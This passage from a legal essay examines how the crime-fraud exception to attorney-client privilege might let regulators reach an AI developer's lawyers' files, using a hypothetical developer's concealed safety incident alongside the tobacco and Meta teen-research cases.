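| Minutes, 18 May | Only any passage about how to hide the incident | Yes, because they show how much the executives wanted to launch on time |
| General counsel's memo, 20 May | Only if somebody asked for it to help with the concealment | Yes |

"Virtually worthless" slightly exaggerates the effect of a relevance test. Marlow would keep its privilege over unrelated matters such as patents, and a company that nobody could link to wrongdoing would keep all of its privilege. But a company accused of hiding an incident would lose privilege over almost everything its lawyers had written about that incident. The English rule on documents that reveal a wrong avoids this result only because it protects genuine requests for advice.

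Suppose the general counsel's memo of 20 May advised Marlow to report the incident, and the executives hid it instead. The memo would be the best proof that they knew their duty, and the regulator could obtain it under a relevance test but not under the existing exception. But executives at the next company to have an incident might not ask for a memo, and then no lawyer would tell them to report it.

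## How much proof is needed and who reads the documents first

If Marlow's executives used the general counsel to hide the 9 May incident, the best evidence is probably in the general counsel's files, but the regulator needs evidence before it can see those files. American federal courts handle this in two stages. A judge first decides whether there is reason to read the disputed documents in private (in camera review). The judge then decides, on a higher standard of proof, whether the regulator may see any of them.

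### From the privilege log to production

Suppose a state subpoenas Marlow's records of the incident, and Marlow lists 60 withheld documents in a privilege log. The state can argue that some of them were never privileged, or it can invoke the crime-fraud exception. To invoke the exception, it must give the judge evidence, and allegations in a complaint don't count. If the evidence justifies it, the judge reads the documents privately, considers Marlow's explanation and makes a final decision on whether the exception applies. If it does, Marlow produces the documents that furthered the wrong and keeps the rest.

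The case of the chief executive's hidden settlements went through all these steps. The grand jury issued its subpoenas on 13 September 2023, and the log of 208 documents followed in December. In January 2024, prosecutors asked the judge to order production, supporting the request with some exhibits that only the judge saw. The judge read the withheld documents, and before he ruled, the chief executive dropped his claim to 38 of them. The judge ordered production of nearly all the rest in June, and the Second Circuit upheld the order in February 2025, 17 months after the subpoenas.

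Richmond argues in *Understanding the Crime–Fraud Exception to the Attorney–Client Privilege and Work Product Immunity* that a judge may be able to find wrongdoing without reading the privileged papers, but can hardly tell which papers furthered the wrongdoing without reading them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, took the same view in 2016 in a case about false statements to the Food and Drug Administration. The trial judge had ordered production of everything the subpoenas covered without reading any of it, and the appeals court sent the case back for him to read the documents.

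### *Zolin* and the private reading

The test for the first stage comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Zolin* (1989). The IRS was investigating the tax returns of L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of the Church of Scientology, and wanted two tapes of conversations with lawyers, which were in a state court's files. It also had partial transcripts from a confidential source. An appeals court refused to consider either the tapes or the transcripts because it required proof of fraud independent of the conversations.

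The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule because many abuses leave no evidence outside the conversation, especially when a client slips an illegal request into otherwise legitimate dealings with a lawyer. But the Court did not want judges to read privileged papers whenever an opponent asked, because clients would then talk less freely and judges would go on "fishing expeditions" for one side. It therefore required the opponent to first show "a factual basis adequate to support a good faith belief by a reasonable person" that the judge's review may reveal evidence that the exception applies.

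Even if the regulator meets this test, the judge can decline to read the documents privately. The judge can consider how many documents there are, how much they matter to the case and how likely they are to establish the exception. Asking the judge to read sixty documents about one incident would be reasonable, but tens of thousands would be too many. The judge can also postpone the reading if unprivileged evidence may turn up first.

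To meet the test, a party can use any relevant evidence that it obtained lawfully and that no court has ruled privileged. The Church objected that this would encourage opponents to get confidential information out of disaffected employees. The Court did not think preventing this was central enough to the purpose of privilege to justify excluding the evidence. When the case went back, the appeals court found that the partial transcripts alone showed the planning of a fraud on the IRS.

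Some courts don't let judges read the documents privately. California's Evidence Code bars judges from demanding privileged information to rule on a claim of privilege, and the state's supreme court applied that rule to lawyers' advice in *Costco*. In a California state court, the case against Marlow would therefore have to rest on evidence from outside the lawyers' files. English judges can inspect disputed documents, but under *West London Pipeline v Total* (2008) they treat this as a last resort.

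### The final standard

*Zolin* left open how much proof the regulator needs at the second stage, and American courts still disagree. The Second Circuit requires probable cause, meaning that a prudent person would have a reasonable basis to suspect a crime or fraud and to think the communications furthered it. An innocent explanation that also fits the facts does not defeat probable cause. The court compared its task to deciding whether the police may search a house, and stressed that it was not finding anybody guilty. The District of Columbia's local courts also require probable cause, and the Superior Court there applied that standard to Meta's research documents in 2025. The federal appeals court in the same city requires evidence that would establish the crime or fraud if the judge or jury believed it.

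The Ninth Circuit's *In re Napster, Inc. Copyright Litigation* (2007) set a higher standard for civil cases. Bertelsmann, a German media company, had lent $50 million to the file-sharing service Napster while music companies were suing it for copyright infringement. The music companies later sued Bertelsmann too, alleging that its lawyers had drafted the loan papers to deceive the courts, partly by leaving out an unwritten deal that let Napster spend up to $10 million of the loan on its legal defence. An email from Napster's chief executive described the deal, but four others at the meeting did not recall making one. The trial judge called the required showing "quite lenient", thought she did not have to consider Bertelsmann's evidence, and ordered the company to hand over its lawyers' communications about the loan.

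The Ninth Circuit reversed her ruling. It held that in a civil case both sides may present evidence, and the party seeking the documents must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the exception applies. The court thought it would be odd to remove such an important protection on less proof than an ordinary civil claim needs. A judge's private reading of the documents, under *Zolin*'s easier test, would help a party whose best evidence was held by the other side. The music companies failed even if all their evidence was true, because the handshake deal looked like ordinary haggling over what "overhead" meant, and companies may structure a transaction to limit their liability.

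For grand juries, the Ninth Circuit requires only reasonable cause, which is more than suspicion but less than a preponderance. Other courts justify the lower standard by grand juries' need for secrecy and speed. *Napster* does not settle which standard applies to an AI regulator's subpoena. A lawsuit to enforce the subpoena is a civil case, which favours the higher standard, but the agency could cite *Morton Salt*, where the U.S. Supreme Court compared agencies to grand juries.

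In *Al Sadeq*, the English court chose the same standard as *Napster*. It rejected calls for a "strong" case of iniquity, as well as the much lower bar Al Sadeq had asked for, a real prospect of proving his allegations. Milbank's *New merits threshold for the 'Iniquity Exception'* (2024) explains that the court refused the lower bar because it could expose communications that were more likely than not privileged. Goudie (2024), in *Legal Professional Privilege (LPP)*, reports that Lord Justice Popplewell's test requires the decision-maker to find, on the evidence then available, that the iniquity probably happened.

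Macfarlanes' *Court of Appeal clarifies the test for the "iniquity exception" to privilege* points out that the company or its lawyers usually make that decision first. They may have to reconsider as more evidence appears. In a London lawsuit, Marlow's own solicitors would have to ask whether their client had probably deceived a regulator. They owe duties to the court and most would take the question seriously, but a client in that position is unlikely to give them all the facts.

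The Court of Appeal also left room for exceptional cases. *Clarifying the Iniquity Exception* (Pert and Nettleford, 2024) says that a court could then compare the harm of wrongly refusing disclosure with the harm of wrongly ordering it, but that Lord Justice Popplewell gave no examples. A regulator whose evidence of a cover-up fell just short of the balance of probabilities might argue that the imminent release of a dangerous model is such a case. The argument is worth making, but the regulator would still need evidence of iniquity, because the court did not say that danger alone could remove privilege.

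To see how much the standard of proof matters, suppose an engineer says the head of research rewrote the record with the general counsel's help. The head of research denies it, and the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the engineer is right. Judges do not usually state such figures, so the last column of the table is only a rough guide.

| Court | Standard for disclosure | Is a 40% chance enough? |
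|---|---|---|
| Second Circuit; D.C. local courts | Probable cause | Probably |
| Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Evidence that would prove the crime or fraud if believed | Probably, if the engineer's account covers every element |
| Ninth Circuit, grand jury | Reasonable cause | Probably |
| Ninth Circuit, civil case | Preponderance of the evidence | No |
| England | Balance of probabilities | No, except perhaps in an exceptional case |

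### An invented example of 1,000 documents

Even a fairly accurate test can expose mostly innocent documents if few of the withheld documents furthered a wrong. Suppose Marlow has withheld 1,000 documents, of which 20 helped to conceal the incident. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any AI developer. A test that exposes 90% of those 20 documents and 10% of the innocent ones would expose 18 of the 20, but also 98 of the other 980.

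| Innocent documents wrongly exposed | Guilty documents found | Innocent documents exposed | Total disclosed | Share of disclosures that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 98 | 116 | 16% |
| 2% | 18 | about 20 | about 38 | 48% |

Cutting the error rate to a fifth removes most of the wrongful disclosures, but slightly more than half of the documents still disclosed are innocent. In practice, a stricter test would also miss more of the guilty documents. If Marlow had concealed nothing, every disclosure would be a mistake, however strict the test.

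If a judge applying the preponderance standard estimates the odds correctly for each document, most disclosures will be right. But a document can look damning on its own, and the reader may forget how many innocent documents look the same. A note to a lawyer that begins "keep this out of the incident log" might be part of a cover-up, or it might come from an engineer who wants advice before logging anything.

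A regulator can increase the share of disclosures that are correct by narrowing its request. If the state requested only 100 documents from the days around the rewriting, and all 20 that should be disclosed were among them, the same 10% test would disclose 26 documents, 18 of them (69%) correctly.

Having the judge read the documents privately also helps, because a mistake at the first stage exposes a document only to the judge. Suppose the judge reads all 116 documents from the first row, identifies 95% of those that fall within the exception and misjudges 5% of the rest. The regulator would get about 22 documents, 17 of which fall within the exception. This is a good reason to make the first threshold low and the second high, as *Zolin* and *Napster* do together. A statute that used probable cause for both thresholds would lose part of the benefit.

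Reading only a sample is less helpful when wrongdoing is rare. A random sample of 50 of the 1,000 documents would contain none of the 20 that involve wrongdoing about 35% of the time. Magistrate Judge Wang read a sample of OpenAI's messages about the deleted datasets, which was a sensible way to see what kind of messages they were. But a judge who finds no wrongdoing in a small sample should be slow to conclude that there is none in the rest.

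### Evidence from outside the lawyers' files

A regulator must meet even the low first threshold before anyone outside the company has read the documents. For an AI developer, the most likely sources of evidence are incident reports, system cards, whistleblower accounts and public statements. Developers publish system cards, usually at a model's release, to report its abilities and test results.

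Suppose Marlow writes in its system card that every staff trial ran with complete logs, and tells the state that the 9 May incident was a planned test. The engineer who filed the original report then tells the state that nobody planned it and that the record was changed on 22 May. Marlow's privilege log lists a message from the head of research to the general counsel on 21 May about "describing the incident". The system card suggests that Marlow made a false statement, and the engineer's account suggests that it did so deliberately. Only the privilege log connects a lawyer with the change to the record. Together, the three would probably persuade a federal judge to read the 21 May message, but not the general counsel's advice on unrelated matters.

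Contradictions are often weaker evidence than they seem. If OpenAI admitted more losses of control to investigators than it had made public, as California alleges, its public disclosure was incomplete. That would be deceit only if OpenAI had said its public list was complete, and it is no evidence of what the lawyers were doing.

A changing explanation has the same weakness. In June 2025 OpenAI tried to withdraw the letters that attributed the deletion of the pirated datasets to "non-use" and replace them with versions that omitted the reason. Judge Stein still rejected the plaintiffs' arguments that OpenAI had waived privilege and that the crime-fraud exception applied. A litigant can withdraw a clumsy statement without having used its lawyers to commit a crime, even if the withdrawal looks bad.

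Whistleblowers can fill this gap because they may know who asked the lawyers for what. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report certain dangers, or violations of the act, to the state's attorney general. Facts are the safest thing for them to pass on. If Marlow's engineer gave the state a copy of the general counsel's memo, Marlow could argue that the privilege belonged to the company and that an employee could not waive it. In *Zolin*, the IRS had obtained its transcripts lawfully, as far as the Court knew, and no judge had yet decided whether they were privileged. A careful regulator would seal the memo and ask a judge before its investigators read it.

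Richmond notes that a party may renew a failed request after more investigation. This gives a regulator that can question engineers and inspect logs an advantage over a private opponent. But this route depends on someone having noticed the incident, and a developer that keeps few records and has loyal staff may never give a judge a reason to review its documents.

### Special masters and filter teams

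If there are too many documents for the judge to read, the court can appoint a special master, a neutral outsider who reads them and recommends rulings. In 2018 a federal judge in Manhattan appointed a retired judge, Barbara Jones, after the FBI seized papers from Donald Trump's lawyer Michael Cohen. The parties can object to the recommendations, and the judge makes the final decision. Richmond would ideally have a special master or a different judge do every private reading, because the judge in charge of the case cannot forget what was in the documents. This problem is greatest when the alleged fraud was on the court itself.

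A filter team is a group of government lawyers and agents who take no other part in the investigation. They read the material first and pass on only what they think is unprivileged. Prosecutors mostly use such teams after a search, when the government already has the files. In *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2006), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to let a filter team be the first to review documents that the government had demanded but not yet received. It thought that a government team might take a narrow view of privilege or accidentally reveal privileged material to the investigators. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit stopped a team from reading a Baltimore law firm's emails, most of which concerned clients who were not under investigation. It held that deciding what is privileged is a job for judges.

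A subpoenaed AI developer still has the documents and can make its own privilege log, so a filter team would add a risk without solving much. A filter team is more useful when a whistleblower has already sent the regulator a mix of privileged and unprivileged files, but even then a judge should settle the disputes.

### Technical evidence and the agency's role

An agency might argue that judges would miss the significance of a safety record because they are not engineers. According to a Justice Department brief, a trial judge in one grand jury case was reluctant to hold a private inquiry because the background events were so complex. Few judges would know what a model's logging tool does or whether switching it off is unusual.

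But the judge has to decide whether somebody used a lawyer to commit or conceal a wrong, not whether Marlow's model is safe. Any careful reader can understand a message that asks how to make an accident look like a planned test. The engineering matters in closer cases. If the head of research says he relabelled the incident because the team really had been testing the model's response to missing logs, the judge needs to know whether the test settings support his account.

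The state can't point out a flaw in that explanation without seeing the documents, and Marlow's lawyers have no reason to. A judge could reduce this imbalance by first having both sides explain the unprivileged logs in open argument. Federal judges can also appoint their own technical expert, or a special master with an engineering background, to read the privileged papers under a duty of secrecy. These steps take time and money, but courts already handle patent cases that are at least as technical.

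Speed is a stronger argument for letting the agency decide alone. Marlow had 12 days between the memo and the launch, and the grand jury case took 17 months. An agency with its own engineers could read 60 documents in a day. But it would be judging its own request, and its officials could not forget a document if a court later ruled that they should not have seen it.

The EU gives its competition regulator, the Commission, less freedom than that. In the 2007 Akzo case, the EU's lower court held that officials were wrong to insist on even a quick look at disputed papers, and wrong to read them before the company could go to court. Since 2011, a company has been able to ask the Commission's hearing officer, who is independent of the investigators, to read a disputed document and give a view on whether it is privileged.

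An agency should be able to demand unprivileged safety records on its own authority, as American agencies already do, with a court available if the company refuses. It could also order Marlow to preserve its files, or question the engineers, without opening anything privileged. A judge should read the privileged documents first, despite the delay, which need not be 17 months if the request is small. A statute could require the company to deliver a few disputed documents to a duty judge within two days. If the judge had to read only the memo of 20 May and the message of 21 May, he or she could rule on both before the launch.

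## Lawyers and harmful product research: the tobacco and Meta cases

Courts have already ruled in cases where lawyers got involved in a company's research into whether its product was harmful. The best-known cases concern cigarettes, and the most recent concern Meta's research on teenagers. The Meta cases are the closest so far to a ruling on AI safety research, because a technology company's researchers wrote the disputed messages about changes its lawyers wanted.

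### Tobacco research under the lawyers

In January 1954 the main American cigarette makers announced in newspaper advertisements that they would pay for independent research into smoking and health. The body they set up later became the Council for Tobacco Research. A board of outside scientists reviewed most of its grants, but from the 1960s the companies' lawyers also chose studies, known as special projects, often to find expert witnesses. According to notes of a 1981 meeting of industry lawyers, one study was handled this way because "we wanted to protect it under the lawyers".

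In 1985, Kendrick Wells, an in-house lawyer at the tobacco manufacturer Brown & Williamson, wrote a memo about removing biological research from the company's files. Wells suggested calling the material "deadwood" and telling staff not to make notes or lists. A paralegal, Merrell Williams, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's papers, which became public in the mid-1990s. The memo is better evidence of what Wells proposed than of what the company then did.

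Some of this was legitimate. A company that expects lawsuits may have its lawyers commission research for its defence, and work-product protection exists partly for that purpose. But plaintiffs said the industry had promised the public independent findings while its lawyers hid the unwelcome ones. If that was true, the lawyers' work helped to continue a fraud, which is the link the crime-fraud exception requires.

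Susan Haines, suing for the estate of a smoker who had died of lung cancer, asked a federal court in New Jersey for papers on the special projects. A magistrate judge refused to apply the exception. In February 1992 the district judge, H. Lee Sarokin, reversed that decision, relying partly on the record of an earlier tobacco trial that the magistrate judge had not considered. He also quoted from the disputed papers in a published opinion.

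In *Haines v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, threw out Sarokin's order without deciding whether the companies had committed fraud. It held that he should have relied only on the magistrate judge's record, and that the papers had to stay sealed until the companies had a chance to appeal. It also held that a judge can decide to read papers privately without hearing the company's evidence. But before weighing the evidence on whether to disclose them, the judge must let the company respond, because the company has an "absolute right to be heard by testimony and argument". The court also removed Sarokin from the case because he no longer looked impartial after his opinion suggested that the industry might be "the king of concealment and disinformation".

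A lawsuit in Minnesota forced tobacco companies to release a large number of their lawyers' files. The state and an insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, sued the industry in 1994, and the companies withheld roughly 200,000 documents as privileged. In May 1997 Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick found enough initial evidence of fraud to have a special master, Mark Gehan, examine the privilege claims. Gehan reviewed the documents by category and read samples. In March 1998 Fitzpatrick followed his recommendations and ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 of the documents.

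Fitzpatrick based the order partly on the exception and partly on the companies' bad faith in claiming privilege over papers that plainly did not qualify, so that number does not show how many documents furthered a fraud. Because the order was based on categories of documents, it probably also disclosed some innocent legal advice.

The companies appealed as far as the U.S. Supreme Court, which refused in April 1998 to delay the release. In May, just before jury deliberations, they settled, agreeing to pay about $6.1 billion to the state and $469 million to the insurer. The settlement also opened a Minneapolis document depository to the public. The case had produced some 30 million pages, nearly all through ordinary demands for unprivileged documents. In 2006, after a long trial in a separate case, federal judge Gladys Kessler found that lawyers had played an "absolutely central role" in the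 industry's fraud.

The Minnesota plaintiffs had help that an AI regulator may not get. They could use Williams's leaked papers, and one manufacturer, Liggett, changed sides in 1997 and admitted that smoking causes cancer. Even so, they waited more than three and a half years for the lawyers' files.

### Four chats about research on teenagers

The District of Columbia sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in October 2023, alleging that it had broken consumer protection law in connection with harm to teenagers. Meta started producing documents the following January. Between March and August 2025, the District told Meta that four of these documents seemed to contain legal advice. Meta took them back and claimed privilege, and the District asked Judge Williams to reject the claim.

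All four were conversations between Meta researchers from between November 2022 and July 2023. Similar lawsuits from around the country had been combined in a federal court in California in October 2022, so Meta was already defending itself when its lawyers gave the advice. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes the conversations:

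- In Documents 1 and 2, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them.
- In Document 3, researchers discussed the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, because of the risk in lawsuits.
- In Document 4, researchers recounted legal advice on a presentation about teenagers' exposure to harmful content, which they had planned to give to executives.

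Judge Williams read the messages privately and assumed they were privileged. The District argued that Meta had waived the privilege, partly because a senior executive had denied in a 2021 interview that the company buried research it disliked. She rejected that argument because a general public denial does not reveal what a lawyer advised. But in October 2025 she applied the crime-fraud exception and gave Meta seven days to produce all four documents.

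She found probable cause to believe that Meta had "sought and heeded" its lawyers' advice in order to obscure its liability in the California litigation. She relied on Judge Wright's wider category of misconduct against the adversary system, which neither of his colleagues had endorsed in 1982, and did not name a particular crime. In a footnote, she said she was not deciding whether Meta had in fact committed any wrong by acting on the advice.

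Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed research findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). Meta asked Williams to reconsider, and the District replied that "the cat is out of the bag", as MLex's *DC opposes Meta motion to reconsider order* (2025) reports. This argument was weak on its own, because a party that returns a privileged document gains no right to it by remembering its contents.

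Williams refused in January 2026. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that she said the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages. Her second reason for the ruling was that the messages, if true, were direct evidence of a consumer fraud.

### The California rulings

Two courts in California refused to apply the exception to the same four documents, a federal court on 12 January and a state court in Los Angeles on 15 January.

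The plaintiffs in the federal case argued that the lawyers had advised spoliation, which means destroying or altering evidence relevant to a lawsuit. The court agreed that such advice would not be privileged but found that the lawyers had not given it. Berman's *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* goes through the court's reasons for that finding.

Documents 1 and 2 concerned the proposal for a research study called MYST. The messages showed that people had discussed changing the proposal's wording, but one of them said that "ultimately" it had not changed. Meta had already produced seven versions of the study. Document 3 was about redesigning the same study, and the court found that its two disputed messages did not mention altering or destroying evidence. For Document 4, the lawyers had suggested several edits to a set of slides, and nobody seriously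 disputed that the slides had changed.

Meta told the court that it still had the earlier versions of everything, including those from before the lawyers' advice, so anyone could find the changes by comparing the texts. The court ordered Meta to hand over the earlier versions and let it keep the messages private. According to *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case* (Yuan, 2026), Meta kept its confidentiality on condition that it produced complete versions. The plaintiffs could renew their request if Meta failed to produce the drafts or they turned out not to exist.

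This was a sensible solution, but it depended on the plaintiffs learning of the advice. Meta had not previously produced any of the versions that predated the lawyers' comments. The plaintiffs got them only through the dispute over the chats, which they knew to pursue partly because Meta had given the chats to the District by mistake.

The California state court laid down a broader rule, under which legal advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it stays privileged as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. An opponent can tell a jury what the research found and that the company did not publish it, but cannot ask what the lawyers said about it.

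The legal database Westlaw dates the federal order 5 June 2026, and Berman cites it that way, but it is evidently the January order in published form, because a brief filed on 26 January already quotes the same sentence about surviving versions. A separate ruling came on 18 May 2026, after a group of state attorneys general had repeatedly tried to get an employee's messages with in-house lawyers who wanted changes to a slide deck. According to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026), Magistrate Judge Peter Kang ordered Meta to produce the original deck but held that the messages were privileged. So the May ruling left the January order in place and reached the same compromise.

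### Why the courts disagreed

| | D.C. Superior Court | Federal court, California | State court, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | Probable cause | Preponderance of the evidence, under Ninth Circuit law for civil cases | Initial evidence that the other side can rebut |
| Meta's later evidence | Refused | Considered | Considered |
| Wrong that would remove privilege | Obscuring liability; later, consumer fraud | Destroying or irreversibly altering evidence | Destroying evidence or concealing it in litigation |
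| Importance of earlier drafts | None | Decisive | Important, as proof that nothing was lost |
| Result | Meta must produce the messages | Meta must produce the drafts and may withhold the messages | Meta may withhold the messages |

The federal court pointed to the difference between D.C. and Ninth Circuit law. The most obvious difference is the standard of proof, but it probably did not decide the outcome. If every earlier draft survived, there is little reason even to suspect that Meta destroyed evidence, so a spoliation claim would have been weak under either standard.

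Meta gave the federal court sworn statements in which the employees denied destroying anything, along with evidence that its lawyers had never told them to delete or alter research data, results or conclusions. Williams refused to consider this material. *Haines* does not bind a D.C. court, but its reasoning suggests that she should have heard Meta's explanation after reading the messages and before ordering their release.

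Williams had some grounds for refusing. Meta had filed two briefs before her October ruling, and it had known since early September that she would read the messages. But a company has to explain its lawyers' advice to defend it, and it should not have to do so before it knows that the judge sees a problem. A short hearing after she read the messages privately would have dealt with this, with a delay of a few weeks.

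The courts disagreed mainly because they defined the wrong differently. For the California courts, the harm would have been the loss of evidence, so the surviving drafts almost completely answered the allegation. Williams thought the misconduct was the attempt to obscure liability, which a company can make while keeping every draft. California's state court could not have followed her, because the state's exception covers only a crime or a fraud.

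### Is it misconduct to advise people to write carefully?

Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to overturn Williams's orders before trial. Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, supported Meta in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which makes the best case against her reasoning.

Company lawyers routinely tell employees to be careful about what they write. They advise engineers to say when they are guessing, and they advise people without legal training not to write "this is negligence" in meeting notes, because a jury may later mistake one person's loose phrase for the company's considered view. Lawyers also review drafts and question claims that go beyond the evidence. All of this makes it harder for an opponent to prove a case, and much of it makes documents more accurate. A rule that treated advice as misconduct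 because it might obscure liability would cover almost any advice about legal risk.

The brief is just as critical of Williams's second reason. People often accuse companies of fraud, and legal advice on the same subject will usually be relevant to the accusation. Williams did not connect the researchers' chats to any false public statement by Meta, so she was applying something close to the relevance test that the Second Circuit rejected in *Roe*. *Misapplying the Crime-Fraud Exception Threatens the Attorney-Client Privilege*, Lawyers for Civil Justice's summary of its own brief, similarly argues that she never identified a crime or fraud that the lawyers had been hired to further.

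The Chamber and NetChoice also warn that companies may stop asking for legal advice and censor themselves instead if they cannot predict which advice will stay private. They add that a plaintiff who alleges fraud could force a settlement by threatening to expose legal advice. The business groups have an obvious interest in making these arguments, but a safety regulator should take the first one seriously, because a researcher who gets no advice on how to describe an alarming result may decide not to describe it.

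The District responds that this advice was not routine. It told Williams that Meta's lawyers had blocked research and had researchers alter it "to stymie law enforcement investigations". The District also argued that several state attorneys general were investigating Meta at the time, as *DC judge correctly ruled Meta likely violated crime-fraud exemption, DC AG says* reports (Hughes, 2025). On this view, the lawyers meant to keep investigators from learning what Meta knew, and advice with that purpose does not help a client obey the law.

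The Chamber is right about Williams's wording, and the District is right that some of this advice, as she described it, went well beyond careful writing. Readers still learn what a researcher thinks if a lawyer has the researcher mark a sentence as an opinion, but they learn less if the lawyer has the researcher remove a finding because an investigator could use it. That is true regardless of how much legal risk the lawyer had in mind.

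Even so, removing a finding from a draft is not automatically a crime or a fraud. The D.C. ruling is hardest to defend on Documents 1 and 2 if, as the California court found, the wording stayed in and the drafts survived. The ruling would be stronger if the District had shown that Meta was misleading parents about the risks and that the lawyers' changes helped it continue.

On 16 July 2026, the D.C. Court of Appeals denied Meta's petition for mandamus, an order that corrects a lower court before a case is over. Appeal courts grant it only for very clear errors. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that it could step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) likewise describes the decision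 narrowly, as a finding of no clear and indisputable error. Williams's order therefore stood, but it gained little authority as a precedent.

### What came out at the trial

A federal trial of four states' claims against Meta took place in Oakland in August 2026. The states wanted to call Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, to testify that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta objected that this testimony would reveal legal advice.

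On 21 August Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude the testimony as a whole. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) quotes her as saying that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are "business advice" and "not protected". She would still examine each communication separately, and she held that one exhibit, consisting entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion, was privileged. She also doubted that Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media.

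In her example, a lawyer tells a researcher in a privileged message to change report A, and the company publishes a revised report, A1. The message may stay secret, but the researcher can normally testify about what was in A. This applies the January order's compromise to a witness instead of a document.

Her remark about business advice could matter more to regulators than the crime-fraud exception. If a lawyer's comments on a study were never privileged, nobody needs to prove wrongdoing to read them. But it was a remark in court by one trial judge, applying the Ninth Circuit's primary purpose test. It is also hard to reconcile with the January order, which let Meta withhold messages that relayed lawyers' comments on research. A state judge in Los Angeles had restricted Sattizahn's testimony in a similar case, and Gonzalez Rogers attributed the difference to California's separate privilege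 law.

The jury heard about another altered document that month. Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data* reports evidence that in-house lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety before it went to Instagram's chief executive, to reduce "litigation exposure risk". "This is all news to me," he said. By then the federal court had twice refused to apply the exception to lawyers' advice on Meta's research, but the states could still show the jury that a document had been changed.

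On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, which ended the trial and settled claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). No jury decided whether Meta had misled the public. The settlement does not prove that the lawyers had helped with a fraud, because a company facing claims that large has many reasons to settle.

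Other plaintiffs also challenged Meta's use of privilege, and in September a federal judge ordered the company to review its privilege claims over 300 documents again. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that the plaintiffs complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation that marks a withheld document in a log. The hats are poor evidence of bad faith. Meta also took a huge batch of documents off its privilege logs months late, as Atkins reported, and that is a better reason for a second look. Fitzpatrick went much further in Minnesota, treating false privilege claims as a ground for disclosure in their own right.

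### Keeping the first version

An AI developer's lawyers could easily give the kind of advice Meta's lawyers gave. Suppose Marlow's evaluation team prepares slides for the executives' meeting of 18 May, and the first version includes the hacking score of 31 in 200. The general counsel asks the team to replace the score with "some offensive capability", because a future plaintiff might find the score. The executives see only the revised version and decide to launch.

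A court that followed Williams might give a regulator the general counsel's message if the regulator could show probable cause to believe that Marlow was trying to obscure its liability. A court that followed the federal order would instead give the regulator both versions of the slides and let Marlow withhold the message. The slides would be more useful to a safety regulator because they show that the model could attack a power company and that the executives may not have known how often it succeeded. The message would mainly help prove why somebody removed the figure, which matters for a penalty but adds no information about the model.

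The general counsel's edit is also dangerous because it kept information from the executives deciding whether to release the model. Instagram's chief executive seems to have been in a similar position. The crime-fraud exception depends on whether a client used a lawyer to wrong somebody else, so it does little when lawyers leave their own client's leaders worse informed. In Marlow's case, nobody had destroyed evidence, and Marlow had not yet lied to anyone outside the company.

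Getting the first version depends on the company having kept it. Meta had a duty to preserve evidence because the lawsuits against it had begun before its lawyers gave the advice. In the United States that duty normally starts only when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, and nobody at Marlow expected one in May. If the evaluation team overwrote the slides as a matter of routine, that would probably be lawful, and the solution that worked in California would fail.

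A legislature could close this gap without changing the law of privilege. It could require developers to keep the raw results of safety tests, and each version of a report or presentation that went to a lawyer or a decision-maker, for a fixed number of years. Most office software already saves earlier versions, so the cost would be modest, although full logs of large tests can take up a lot of storage. Regulators would also have to ask for every version, since Meta's example suggests that a company may not volunteer the early ones.

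Staff could evade the rule by asking a lawyer what to write before they wrote anything. The raw test results would exist even if nobody wrote an honest summary, so a regulator with the record of all 200 attempts could count the 31 successes itself.

Preserved versions are no help when the research never took place, and Williams's order describes efforts by Meta's lawyers to block studies as well as edit them. If Marlow's general counsel had advised against running the hacking test, the only record of that decision might be a privileged message, which would stay privileged under the California state court's rule. A regulator could still compare the tests in Marlow's published safety framework with the ones Marlow ran, and ask the evaluation team about any that were missing.

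## Exceptions based on danger instead of wrongdoing

The crime-fraud exception depends on what a client used its lawyers for, so the judges in the Meta cases did not have to decide how much danger teenagers were in. A danger exception lifts secrecy when there is a threat of serious harm, whether or not anyone has done wrong. Most existing danger exceptions allow or require an insider to give a warning but do not let a regulator demand documents, so a legislature would have to adapt them for AI developers.

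### The psychiatrist's warning in *Smith v. Jones*

The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Jones v. Smith* (1999), usually called *Smith v. Jones*. Both names are pseudonyms. Jones faced trial for attacking a prostitute in Vancouver, and his lawyer sent him to a psychiatrist, Smith, whose opinion might help the defence. The lawyer assured Jones the interview was privileged. Jones told Smith that he had planned to kill the woman, had prepared his basement for it, and meant her to be a "trial run" for killing others.

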